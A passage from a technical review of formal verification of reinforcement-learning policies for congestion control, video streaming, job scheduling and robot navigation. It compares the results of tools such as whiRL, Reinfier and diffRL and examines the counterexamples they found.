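| Immediate decrease | Poor | The rate fails to fall at a single step |
| Eventual decrease | Poor | The rate never falls |

Immediate decrease is a safety property and the other three are liveness properties. The numerical limits are, by the team's own account, fairly arbitrary.

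The liveness properties are also weaker than they sound, because every state outside the stated conditions counts as good. Suppose every tenth measurement has a latency ratio of 1.02 and the others are perfect. Each history contains one entry outside the excellent range, so a controller that never raised its rate would still satisfy the eventual-increase property. On a link with a large buffer, congestion first appears as rising delay, which neither set of conditions covers.

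### whiRL's four results

For no freezing, whiRL found no violation at any k up to 10.

Eventual increase fails at k = 2. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate to the minimum and stays there, even though conditions remain excellent. This could happen on a real link, because a sender that slows down on an uncongested link still sees low delay and no loss.

Together, these two results reveal more than either does separately. Under the published formula, a cycle with k = 2 is a single state that leads back to itself. Since each new state is the old one shifted by one entry, all ten entries must be identical. whiRL found a steady history of this kind for which the output is zero or negative. It found none for which the output is exactly zero, because that would have violated no freezing at k = 2. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so it cannot go from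 negative to positive without passing through zero. The verified network therefore lowers its rate for every steady history in the excellent range. (Eliyahu and colleagues also describe cycles of length 2 in which two observations alternate. If their k = 2 refers to those, this conclusion does not follow.)

Immediate decrease failed at k = 1. In the counterexample, losses are high and fluctuating, and Aurora keeps its rate unchanged.

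For eventual decrease, whiRL found no cycle at any k up to 8 and timed out at 9 and 10. This is compatible with the failure of immediate decrease, since a controller can fail to lower its sending rate at one step and lower it at the next.

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran the four checks after each of seven training episodes. The network passed the "no freezing" and "eventual decrease" checks every time but always failed the other two, so more training of the same kind did not appear to help.

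### Two incompatible answers on eventual increase

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties by k-induction. The proof of eventual increase succeeded at k = 2 within a few seconds, and the proof of eventual decrease succeeded at k = 5. They say both properties were formulated in the first paper.

The proof of eventual decrease is consistent with the earlier result and would also settle the queries that had timed out. If every five consecutive states include a decrease, a cycle of any length must include one too, because repeating a cycle without a decrease would produce five consecutive states without one.

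whiRL 2.0's proof of eventual increase contradicts whiRL's earlier counterexample. The k-induction query is SAT if there are k linked states in which conditions are excellent and the rate does not rise. whiRL's counterexample is a cycle of such states, so repeating it gives a run of any length k. For the same network and constraints, the query must therefore be SAT at every k, but whiRL 2.0 reported UNSAT at k = 2.

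Amir and colleagues do not discuss the contradiction. They write that whiRL could not verify the two liveness properties. A refuted property cannot be verified, so this is accurate, but the wording suggests that the question was still open. They also cite the first paper as evidence that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, and they go on to bound the size of this fault. The fault appears in the first paper's counterexample to eventual increase.

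Different limits for "excellent" probably don't explain the contradiction. Amir and colleagues use a variable ε in the latency limits where the first paper uses 0.01, but a steady history with a latency gradient of 0 and both ratios equal to 1 is excellent for every ε. If the first paper's k = 2 result refers to a single repeated state, that paper's network lowers the rate for this history too.

The two teams may have verified different networks. Both describe a network with 48 neurons, but training the same design twice can produce different weights. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to compare controllers, and do not say whether the network in the liveness proofs is the one from the first paper.

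The other possibility is an encoding error that excludes runs the query should allow, such as an indexing mistake like the one in the published toy example. Checking the solver's proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof would be valid for the query as written, even though that query differs from the intended one.

The slides for Amir and colleagues' October 2021 conference talk do not resolve the matter. They list all four properties, but with no horizon above 2, which does not match the k = 5 in the paper. If the network is the one that failed immediate decrease, the k for eventual decrease cannot be 1, because at k = 1 the induction query checks for a single state with heavy loss and no decrease, and the counterexample to immediate decrease is such a state.

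### Reinfier's re-check

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Reinfier and Reintrainer*, a revised version of the paper that introduced the DRLP language, ran the same four properties through their own tool. The table compares the three sets of results:

| Property | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 | Reinfier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No freezing | No violation up to k = 10 | – | Proved |
| Eventual increase | Refuted at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 | Refuted |
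| Immediate decrease | Refuted at k = 1 | – | Refuted |
| Eventual decrease | No violation up to k = 8 | Proved at k = 5 | Refuted |

Yang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an incorrectly encoded property in whiRL and report that the whiRL team confirmed a mistake in its papers. They do not say which constraint was wrong.

The mistake appears to concern eventual decrease. Yang and colleagues cite both whiRL papers but list only one whiRL verdict for each property. For eventual increase they list "falsified", as in the first paper, so their comparison shows no disagreement there. They do not mention the claimed proof of this property in whiRL 2.0. The confirmed mistake may also have affected that proof, but their account does not establish this.

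The refutation of eventual decrease is hard to interpret because each tool searches for a different kind of counterexample. whiRL searches for a cycle without a decrease, whiRL 2.0 searches for any k consecutive states without a decrease, and Reinfier also requires those k states to be distinct.

Suppose Aurora could keep its rate unchanged for three steps of heavy loss but always lowered it at the fourth. Reinfier would find a violation at k = 3, whiRL would correctly find no cycle, and whiRL 2.0 could prove at k = 5 that the rate eventually falls. The three results conflict only if Reinfier's run has at least five states, but Yang and colleagues do not give its length.

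The run may be a single state. Reinfier's bounded search starts at k = 1, where eventual decrease and immediate decrease are the same query. A network that fails immediate decrease therefore also fails eventual decrease, even if it makes the decrease at the next step.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. They let the ten sending ratios lie anywhere between a lower limit L and 100, and searched for the value of L above which the property holds. They report L = 50.11 for both immediate and eventual decrease. If the check of eventual decrease had covered several steps, it would probably have succeeded at a lower L, because a violation would have to last longer. The two thresholds may still differ slightly, because 50.11 is the eighth midpoint of a binary search between 1 and 100, which locates each threshold only to within about 0.4.

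A lower limit of 50 is very high, since it means at least 98% of packets are lost. This threshold probably depends more on how much the ratios vary than on how large they are. Some of the Aurora networks that Amir and colleagues trained failed only when the highest ratio was at least twice the lowest. Such a network would start to behave correctly at a lower limit of about 50 with an upper limit of 100, or about 5 with an upper limit of 10. The upper limit of 100 does not weaken Reinfier's refutation, because a violation with ratios between 2 and 100 also violates the original property, which only requires ratios of at least 2.

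Yang and colleagues argue that a clearer language for writing properties would prevent encoding errors. Their language, DRLP, does shorten the constraints, but their tables contain what looks like a similar error. In one test, the latency ratio ranges from a variable lower limit to 1.01, and the lower limit can be as high as 100. The range is empty whenever the lower limit exceeds 1.01, so the property should hold trivially for almost every limit. Yet the reported threshold is 98.07, which suggests that the program used a different range from the printed one.

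### A simpler test of eventual increase

A single calculation may refute eventual increase for a given network. The tester computes the network's output with all ten latency gradients set to 0 and all twenty ratios set to 1. If the output is zero or negative, the network will never raise its rate while conditions stay perfect, and no choice of k can produce a valid proof. If the output is positive, the property may fail for some other history, so the solver is still needed.

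Yang and colleagues may have published the result of this calculation without saying so. In one experiment, they start from an input with an output of −1.119 and search for the nearest input with a positive output. Their table gives conflicting values for the starting input. One row lists a latency gradient of 2, a latency ratio of 2 and a sending ratio of 10, which describes severe congestion, so a negative output would be correct. But the search ranges in the same column are centred on 0, 1 and 1, the values for perfect conditions. If those ranges are right, the network in their study lowers its rate on a perfect link, as the first whiRL paper found. Yang and colleagues do not identify the trained network they used, so even this result would not show which network whiRL 2.0 had verified.

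### Conditions just outside the four properties

The four properties describe Aurora's behaviour in two narrow sets of conditions. Yang and colleagues also used Reinfier's breakpoint search to examine what happens when the limits change. The search varies a number in the property until the verdict changes, much like whiRL 2.0's search for a bound.

Under heavy loss with low delay, Aurora's output always stays below about 86, which is a weak guarantee because the output should be negative. When delay also rises, the network always lowers its rate if the latency gradient is at least 0.6, the latency ratio at least 1.4 and the sending ratio at least 2.87. Its failure to slow down therefore seems tied to links where packets disappear without an increase in delay. An engineer could use this result to decide when a hand-written rule should take over from the network.

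The no-freezing result does not extend far beyond the excellent range. Reinfier found a history for which the output is roughly 0 after the latency ratio's range was widened by 0.10 and the sending ratio's by 0.17. However, the ranges were widened in both directions and include ratios below 1, so this history may be impossible.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output:

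| Starting values (gradient, latency ratio, sending ratio) | Change allowed | Limit on the change in output | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 10 | 0.01 in both ratios | 0.05 | Proved |
| −0.7, 0.5, 1 | 0.01 in gradient and latency ratio | 0.05 | Refuted |
| 0, 1.05, 1 | Up to 20 in sending ratio, 0.005 in the others | 1 | Refuted |
| 0, 1.05, 1 | Sending ratio falls by 0.05, 0.005 in the others | 0.3 | Refuted |

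The three refutations are less worrying than they seem. The second row starts from a latency ratio of 0.5, which cannot occur. In the fourth, the sending ratio falls to 0.95, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge would mean that more packets arrive than were sent. The third row allows the sending ratio to rise from 1 to 21, which means about 95% of packets are lost. A good congestion controller should react strongly to such loss, so this property arguably requires the wrong behaviour.

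Yang and colleagues found that the latency gradient had the greatest influence on the output. At the four inputs they tested, all with a gradient of 0 and each ratio set to either 1 or 2, a much smaller change in the gradient than in either ratio was enough to alter the output. All four original properties keep the gradient between −0.01 and 0.01, so they hold the most influential input almost constant. This makes the queries easier to solve but leaves out the situations in which Aurora's decisions change most.

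As a cross-check, Yang and colleagues compared Reinfier with UINT, a tool by Huang and colleagues (2023) that also uses an SMT solver to analyze how a network makes decisions. From each of two starting points, both tools found essentially the same nearest input that reverses the sign of Aurora's output. This supports Reinfier's handling of single decisions but does not test the multi-step encoding, where the disagreement with whiRL lies.

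Researchers have also used mixed-integer programming to find adversarial attacks on learned networked systems. Amir and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dethise, Canini and Narodytska as an example. These attacks are small changes to an agent's input, chosen to make it act badly. They expose a weakness in a particular decision, whereas the liveness properties concern whether Aurora eventually corrects its rate.

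## Pensieve and DeepRM: video streaming and job scheduling

A video player downloads a video in chunks, here four seconds long, and stores them in a buffer until it plays them. Before downloading each chunk, it chooses a bitrate, the amount of data per second of video. A chunk with a higher bitrate looks sharper but takes longer to download. If the buffer runs empty, the video freezes while the player waits for the next chunk, a delay called rebuffering.

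Pensieve is a DRL policy that makes this choice. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) lists its six options as 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). The policy has 25 inputs:

- the bitrate of the last chunk;
- the number of seconds of video in the buffer;
- the download times of the last eight chunks;
- the network throughput during those eight downloads;
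- the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates;
- the number of chunks left in the video.

whiRL's runs start with one chunk already downloaded at the default bitrate, which is the second lowest. At each step, T shifts both histories, subtracts one from the number of remaining chunks, and records the bitrate and chunk size that result from the policy's choice.

The published T has no rule for how the buffer changes. In a real player, if the buffer holds b seconds of video and the next chunk takes d seconds to download, the buffer holds ReLU(b − d) + 4 seconds after the download. This rule is piecewise linear, so T could have included it. Without it, the solver may return a series of buffer levels that no player would produce.

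### Short videos at the lowest quality

Eliyahu and colleagues checked two bounded liveness properties, one for good conditions and one for poor conditions:

| Conditions at every step | What would violate the property | Result for k = 2 to 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good: at least 4 seconds in the buffer, downloads faster than 4 seconds | Every decision picks the lowest bitrate | Violation at every k |
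| Poor: 4 seconds in the buffer, downloads slower than 4 seconds | No decision picks the lowest bitrate | No violation found |

In each counterexample for good conditions, Pensieve streams all but the first chunk of a 12- to 36-second video at the lowest bitrate. Eliyahu and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the reward function penalizes rebuffering so heavily that the policy learns to avoid it above all. They suggest that a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might help. They also checked the network during ten training episodes and found that it learned very early to satisfy the property that held at the end of training.

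The condition for good downloads can hold even when staying at the lowest bitrate is correct. For example, a 300 kbps chunk contains 1,200 kilobits. If it takes 3.9 seconds to download, the throughput is about 308 kbps, and a 750 kbps chunk would take almost 10 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues report that the inputs in their counterexamples showed that higher bitrates "could and should have been selected", but the property does not guarantee this, and they do not list the download times.

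The result for poor conditions is weaker than it sounds, because choosing the lowest bitrate once satisfies the property. A policy that streamed seven chunks at 4,300 kbps and one at 300 kbps would pass at k = 8.

Both results also concern very short videos. *Learning in situ* (2019), which included Pensieve in a live streaming experiment, set the video length to 43,200 chunks, or 24 hours, so that the policy's input would not indicate that the video would end during a session. A policy may behave quite differently with an input that large than with one below ten.

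### The proof for poor conditions

Amir and colleagues later reported a proof that Pensieve lowers the resolution in poor conditions, under assumptions they call realistic. It used k-induction with k = 1 and took about 20 minutes. The appendix to their paper gives the exact constraints, which are much narrower than the description:

| | Property as described | Property in the appendix |
| --- | --- | --- |
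| Download times | Long | All eight equal, at 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, … or 15.0 seconds |
| Last bitrate | Not specified | The second lowest |
| Buffer | Small | Exactly 4 seconds |
| Decision | A lower resolution | Any resolution except the highest |

Fixing the download times avoids multiplying throughput by download time as two variables, as it did in whiRL's earlier queries. Amir and colleagues checked 111 separate values, averaging about 11 seconds of computation each.

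The number of remaining chunks can take any value in its range. Judging by the formula, the throughputs also seem to assume the second-lowest bitrate, though this isn't explicit. If they do, the number of remaining chunks is the only free input, and each check covers a line segment in a 25-dimensional space. The checks don't cover a download history of 5, 9 and 6 seconds, or one in which every download took 4.05 seconds.

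Bounds on the throughput could close the gaps between the tested values. For chunks at 750 kbps, one query could let every download time vary from 4.0 to 4.1 seconds and every throughput from 731 to 750 kbps. Histories that mix fast and slow downloads would need wider ranges.

The condition on the output is also weak. Of the five bitrates it permits, one is lower than the last chunk's 750 kbps, one is the same, and three are higher. If each download took 15 seconds, the throughput would be 200 kbps, and Pensieve could still request a chunk at 2,850 kbps without violating the condition. That chunk would take 57 seconds to download.

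This proof does not extend the earlier bounded result to longer videos. The earlier property requires the policy to pick the lowest bitrate at least once, whereas the proof only rules out the highest. The two results also cover almost entirely different states. The proof assumes a full history throughout, but in whiRL's runs the history starts with one real entry and gains one per step, so it is full only in the eighth and last state checked. And if Pensieve responds to poor conditions by picking 300 kbps, the next state falls outside the proof because its last bitrate is different.

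### DeepRM's four properties

DeepRM assigns the processors and memory of a computing cluster to waiting jobs. Its input shows how much of each resource is in use, what the jobs in a short queue need, and how many more jobs are in the backlog behind them. At each step it either starts one job from the queue or waits. As with Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues verified a version that always takes the top-scoring action.

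In the verified system the cluster has 10 units of processing power and 10 of memory, and the queue has five places. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step. A large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. Eliyahu and colleagues defined four safety properties:

| Property | Resources in use | Queue | Required decision | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Five small jobs | Start a job | Proved |
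| 2 | None | One large job | Start the job | Refuted |
| 3 | All | Five small jobs | Wait | Refuted |
| 4 | All | Five large jobs | Wait | Refuted |

Each query took several seconds. The three counterexamples appeared with a single decision (k = 1), and the proof of property 1 needs no unrolling because a bad state is defined only by the policy's input and output.

It is not clear which property they proved. When they report the result for property 1, they explain that DeepRM will start a single large job if all resources are free. That is their definition of property 2, which the same paragraph lists as refuted. Amir and colleagues give a third version, in which all resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs, and leave out the property about a single large job.

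### Job 2 always outranks waiting

Amir and colleagues replaced the separate cases with one query. They let every resource-use input take any value from 0 to 1, and filled the queue with five identical jobs, either small or large. whiRL 2.0 proved within a few seconds that DeepRM always gives a higher score to starting job 2 than to waiting.

Waiting is therefore never the top-scoring action when the queue is full of identical jobs. This settles the properties about five small jobs, whether the cluster is empty, half full or completely full. It also means that the counterexamples to properties 3 and 4 were typical, because DeepRM tries to start a job every time, even with no resources free. Eliyahu and colleagues had found one failing input for each property, which a reader could have taken for a rare exception.

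The proof does not settle the case of a single large job, because that queue has four empty places. It also does not show that DeepRM always picks job 2. If waiting scored 1, job 2 scored 2 and job 4 scored 3, the proved inequality would hold, but the policy would start job 4. Amir and colleagues nevertheless describe the policy as biased towards job 2 and attribute the bias to poor training.

The harm this fault does depends on the software around the network. If the cluster rejects a job that does not fit, trying to start one has the same effect as waiting. If the training environment also worked this way, training would have done little to teach the policy the difference. Eliyahu and colleagues mention that some of the three systems they studied already have checks that override the network, but do not say which.

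A bias towards one place in the queue could have a more serious effect over time. When a job starts, another from the backlog may take its place. If the policy kept picking the job in place 2 and the backlog never ran out, the other four jobs would never start. Neither paper reports checking for this, which would involve looking at many decisions in a row.

### Decima and dishonest users

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, did check sequences of scheduling decisions. They studied Decima, which schedules jobs made up of several stages, some of which need the results of others. Decima uses a graph neural network (GNN), which represents each stage as a node and passes information along the links between nodes. Decima scores every stage that is ready to run and starts the highest-scoring one.

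Eliyahu and colleagues list Decima with only 48 neurons, but neuron count is a poor measure of how hard a query is. Decima's GNN passes information between nodes repeatedly, and unrolling these steps gives a network with over 100 layers. Ordinary bounds become very loose at that depth, even for a single decision.

The team's tool, vegas, tightens the bounds by working backward as well as forward. It first computes a range for each neuron from the allowed inputs. It then assumes that the property fails and works out what values the earlier layers would need. In one small example, a violation would require a certain neuron to be at most −1.5, but its lower bound from the forward pass is −0.1. The violation is therefore impossible, and the solver does not need to split any activation functions into cases.

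The main property is strategy-proofness, which means that users cannot get their jobs done sooner by describing them falsely. A false description may affect decisions long after the first, so vegas goes through possible sequences of decisions, calling its single-step verifier at each step. If three stages were ready at each of four steps, there could be 81 sequences. vegas saves time by reusing the parts of the encoding that stay the same from one step to the next.

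Wu and colleagues proved that Decima is strategy-proof in many, but not all, of the cases they tested. Each result applies to variations of a particular set of jobs. They could not prove the property for every possible set and left that to future work.

### Comparing two copies of a streaming policy

The most extensive recent study of Pensieve is *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* by Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026). They criticize whiRL and similar tools for checking only "point properties", which concern behaviour around one chosen input. This criticism describes the whiRL 2.0 proof for Pensieve well but is less fair to the Aurora queries, which let inputs vary over ranges.

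Their tool, diffRL, also puts copies of the policy into one query, but the copies do not stand for successive time steps. They receive two slightly different versions of the same situation, x and x + s, and the query compares the two decisions. Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties of Pensieve:

- If throughput rises, the bitrate should not fall.
- If the buffer is fuller, the bitrate should not fall.
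- Small changes in any of the inputs should not change the bitrate much.

This approach doesn't require anyone to know the correct bitrate for a given situation. But the solver needs fixed actions, so diffRL runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of decisions, such as 4,300 kbps in the first copy and 300 kbps in the second. The first two properties need six queries each, and the third needs twelve.

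The inputs may differ by at most 0.01, and the tolerance for bitrate changes is fairly generous. Zangooei and colleagues describe a violation as a change of more than three levels, but the smallest change among the pairs they list is exactly three. A policy that dropped one level each time throughput rose by 0.01 would pass every query, although it could fall from the highest bitrate to the lowest over a rise of 0.05.

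They tested two sizes of network at several points in training, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Marabou could not read this version of Pensieve, which first processes each group of inputs separately, so they used α,β-CROWN and Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver. The solvers settled most queries when each input was restricted to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out with the full ranges. Violations of the throughput property became rarer as the larger network trained, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after more training.

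If the six chunk sizes are fixed and the other 19 inputs vary, restricting each input to the middle 80% of its range leaves only about 1.4% of all combinations. The excluded combinations include those with the lowest throughputs and the emptiest buffers, where a bad decision is most likely to freeze the video.

Network size again made a large difference. The smaller network, with about 27,000 parameters, earned almost the same reward as the larger one, with about 103,000, but produced about 45% fewer timeouts. The choice of solver also mattered. For the larger network, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one of the two solvers.

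diffRL looks at one decision at a time, and Zangooei and colleagues argue that this is enough because the result holds for every input in the range, however the system got there. That is true for the properties they check. But a policy that always picked 300 kbps would satisfy all three, and this is exactly the behaviour that whiRL's first Pensieve property is meant to catch. They acknowledge that a constant policy passes, and recommend their checks for policies that already perform well.

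The same study covers CMARS, a policy that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, diffRL found a fault. When the mobile network was lightly loaded, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001 of their range raised the allocation from 3 units to 29, out of about 30 available.

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* derives properties for Pensieve from two hand-written streaming algorithms, one based on the buffer level and one that plans ahead. This could replace hand-chosen thresholds, such as the four-second download time, though the properties then depend on how good the algorithms are.

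The annual verification competition already included learned bitrate selection in 2024 (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a new version of the competition's file format can describe several applications of one network, as both diffRL and whiRL require. It also allows nonlinear operations, so a user could state directly that throughput multiplied by download time equals chunk size. Being able to express such a query does not mean a tool can solve it, and the competing tools still fell back on the old format for constructs they did not recognize.

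## Robot navigation without a map: collisions and endless loops

A robot crossing an unfamiliar room relies only on its sensor readings, and every move changes those readings. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used Marabou to check 780 policies for such a robot, with some queries covering 12 consecutive decisions. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% in training, but all but two failed at least one check.

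### The robot and its policies

The Turtlebot 3 is a small wheeled research robot, about 18 cm across. It measures distances with a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser beams. The policy has nine inputs:

- the distance to the nearest obstacle in seven directions, 30° apart, up to one metre away;
- the direction of the target, relative to the robot's heading;
- the distance to the target.

The seven beams cover the half-circle in front of the robot. At each step the policy picks one of three actions: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left or turn 30° right. The robot turns on the spot, so only the forward action changes its position.

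The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. An earlier design for the same task had 64 neurons per layer and five actions. The team reduced both numbers to make verification easier and reported similar rewards.

They compared three training algorithms. DDQN learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. PPO also does this, but it uses a second network to estimate how good a situation is and limits how much each update can change the policy. If d is the distance to the target, the reward at each step was

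3 · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001,

plus 1 for reaching the target or minus 1 for a collision. Each algorithm ran with 52 random seeds, and the team kept five versions from each run, saved after different amounts of training. This gave 260 policies per algorithm.

### Collisions after one decision

A collision query describes a robot that has an obstacle close in front of it and room to turn away. The solver searches for an input that meets these conditions:

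- The reading straight ahead is between 13.5 and 18.5 cm.
- The other six readings are at least 20 cm.
- The target may lie in any direction, but the robot has not yet reached it.
- The forward action has the highest score.

The lidar sits in the middle of the robot, and the team allows no obstacle closer than 13.5 cm to it. If the robot moves 5 cm towards an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away, it breaks that limit and then collides within two steps. Two more queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right instead.

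As with Aurora, any combination of readings may occur at any time, so a query with one copy of the policy covers every step of a run.

The solver counted a forward move as a violation only if its score beat the others by a set margin. Amir and colleagues chose a margin larger than the winning action's lead in 75% of sampled decisions, to compare algorithms whose scores have different scales. But the robot takes the top-scoring action however small its lead. An UNSAT answer therefore doesn't rule out a collision, and the true number of faulty policies may be higher than reported.

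### Loops on the spot

The natural liveness property is that the robot eventually reaches its target. Without a map, nobody can specify the lidar readings after a forward step. Turning is much simpler because the turning angle equals the angle between neighbouring beams. If the readings from left to right are l₁, l₂, …, l₇ and the robot turns right, the next readings are l₂, l₃, …, l₇, l₈, and only l₈ is new. This is the same sliding window as in Aurora, except that it moves through space instead of time.

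The team therefore searched for loops in which the robot turns forever without driving forward, whether by alternating between right and left, turning only left, or turning only right.

These three cases cover every possible loop on the spot. If the robot turns right and then left, it is back at its original heading, sees what it saw before and turns right again, so it alternates forever. A robot that always turns the same way returns to its original heading after 360/30 = 12 turns.

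| Loop | Copies of the policy | ReLUs | Inputs | Inputs the solver can choose freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, left, right, left, … | 2 | 64 | 18 | 10 |
| Twelve turns in one direction | 12 | 384 | 108 | 14 |

The last column shows how much the sliding window helps. From a fixed position, 12 distances describe the surroundings, one for every 30°. These determine all 84 lidar inputs in the 12-step query, leaving only the target's distance and initial direction to choose.

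The target's direction is a number from 0 to 1 that changes by 1/12 with each turn. This number would normally jump from 1 back to 0 during a full rotation, but the query avoids the jump by starting at one end of the range. The query still covers every full rotation, because the robot passes through such a starting point each time around.

All lidar readings in the loop queries are at least 20 cm, so the robot always has room to drive forward. These queries fix the sequence of actions in advance, and the return to the starting state follows from the geometry, unlike in whiRL's general cycle query.

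### Results for 780 policies

The table lists the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation. The numbers in brackets are queries without an answer:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle ahead and right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
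| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Endless left turns | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Endless right turns | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

The collision queries usually took seconds, and the alternating ones took minutes. The 12-step queries usually took a few hours, and about 450 of the 1,560 reached the 12-hour limit. Each 12-step query contains as many ReLUs as Aurora's longest completed query, which also took hours.

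Timeouts make the rotation results harder to compare. The team reports that 44.8% of DDQN policies, 30.7% of Reinforce policies and 12.4% of PPO policies entered endless loops, but these are shares of the queries that Marabou settled. Depending on how the unanswered queries would have turned out, the true shares could be anywhere from 22% to 73% for DDQN, 24% to 46% for Reinforce, and 11% to 24% for PPO. PPO did better than Reinforce in any case, but DDQN may not have been the worst.

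In total, 752 policies failed at least one collision query. Of the 28 that passed all three, 26 failed a loop query. A policy can pass the collision queries by never driving forward, but it must then turn on the spot forever, so policies need to be checked with both kinds of query.

The two policies that passed every check were both trained with PPO. A binary search over the forward distance reading showed that one may drive forward when an obstacle is slightly more than 42 cm away, while the other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm. A robot that cautious may be unable to reach a target next to a wall.

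More training sometimes removed a good property. In 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, one version passed a rotation query and a later version from the same run failed it. More than half of DDQN's rotation queries had no answer, so its true count could be higher.

### Why successful policies failed

A success rate describes the situations that training produces, while the solver can choose any combination of readings and target positions. For example, it can place a single post directly in front of the robot and set the target at whatever angle makes the policy drive forward. Such scenes are physically possible, since small obstacles can produce almost any set of seven readings, but they may be very rare, and the queries don't measure how rare.

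The reward also did little to discourage loops. A turn leaves the distance to the target unchanged, so its penalty is only 0.001. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, turning forever adds up to a penalty of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an immediate collision. The robot also misses the reward for reaching the target, but turning may still give a higher return if moving on is likely to end in a collision.

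Randomness in training can hide loops too. Reinforce and PPO policies pick actions at random during training, and a random forward step is enough to end a loop. The verified versions always take the top-scoring action, so they can't escape a loop this way.

### Comparison with a gradient-based attack

A gradient-based attack is a cheaper way to look for violations. It starts from one input, calculates which small change would most increase the score of the wrong action, makes that change and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran the Basic Iterative Method, a standard attack of this kind, on all the collision properties, with the same margin as in the solver's queries:

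| Algorithm | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by Marabou | Share found by the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

The attack can't prove that a property holds, whereas Marabou did so for the other 214 collision queries. But a better attack would probably have found more violations. The team ran it only once per query, starting from the middle of every input range, and allowed 40 steps of 0.01. No input could move by more than 0.4, so the attack never reached target directions in the lowest or highest tenth of the range. Restarting from random points would have taken little extra computation.

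They limited the comparison to collisions because they consider gradient attacks inadequate for queries with several steps. That view seems too pessimistic for loops. A program could compute all 108 inputs of a 12-step query from its 14 free ones, so an attack could adjust just those 14.

### From "no violation" to "safe"

The three collision queries don't cover an ordinary flat wall. If the robot faces a wall 15 cm away, the beams 30° to either side hit it at 15/cos 30° ≈ 17.3 cm, so three readings are below 20 cm. Each query allows only one reading that low. A policy could therefore pass all three queries and still drive straight at a wall, from 25 cm away to 20, 15 and then 10 cm. The two policies that passed probably wouldn't do this, because the search over the straight-ahead reading suggests they stop much earlier.

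No policy with these inputs could detect an obstacle that lies entirely between two beams. For example, the beams would miss a chair leg 20 cm away and 15° to one side, but the robot would hit it because the leg is only about 5 cm from the line along which the robot's centre moves.

The queries also assume perfect sensors. If the lidar reports 21 cm for an obstacle that is really 18 cm away, the state falls outside the collision queries. Noise may also free a robot from a loop that the solver found, or keep a robot turning even though no exact loop exists. The constraints could allow for noise by letting each reading change by, say, 1 cm as it shifts to the next beam. They would remain linear, but the solver would have many more values to choose.

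Real motion is also less exact than the model. If the wheels slip and the robot turns 28° instead of 30°, the readings no longer shift exactly from one beam to the next. A person walking past would also disrupt this shift, and could step into the robot's path after it had made a safe decision. The loop queries exclude forward moves, so a robot that drove around the same table forever would pass them.

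The team tested some of the faulty policies on a real Turtlebot and reports that they showed the unwanted behaviour. The evidence is a short video, which doesn't give the number of trials or how often each fault appeared. It suggests that violations found in the idealized model can also occur on a physical robot, but it gives little evidence about whether policies that pass are safe.

### Checking single steps in later work

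Later studies of navigation have mostly gone back to verifying single decisions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses five collision constraints for obstacles in front of the robot and to its sides. The paper states that absolute safety cannot be guaranteed because of the robot's freedom of movement, so it uses these constraints instead.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, measured how a one-step check relates to real collisions. For each state along a run, they computed bounds on the actions the policy could take if its inputs were off by up to 0.01. They simulated nine actions within those bounds for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. They state explicitly that this does not prove the whole run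 safe.

| | Simulation | Real robot, 500 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the target | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States that passed the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Collisions became almost five times as common, but the share of safe states hardly changed. He and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins on a real robot. It also shows that the share of safe states is a poor predictor of collisions. Their computing times imply about 90 states per run, so even when 99.1% of states are safe, an average run includes nearly one unsafe state. In the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states were still classed as safe.

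### Counting unsafe inputs and histories

A SAT answer does not distinguish a policy with one tiny unsafe region from one that is unsafe almost everywhere. Several groups therefore try to find all the violating inputs or estimate their share. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues note that solving this problem exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. In one aircraft example, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 to 13 seconds.

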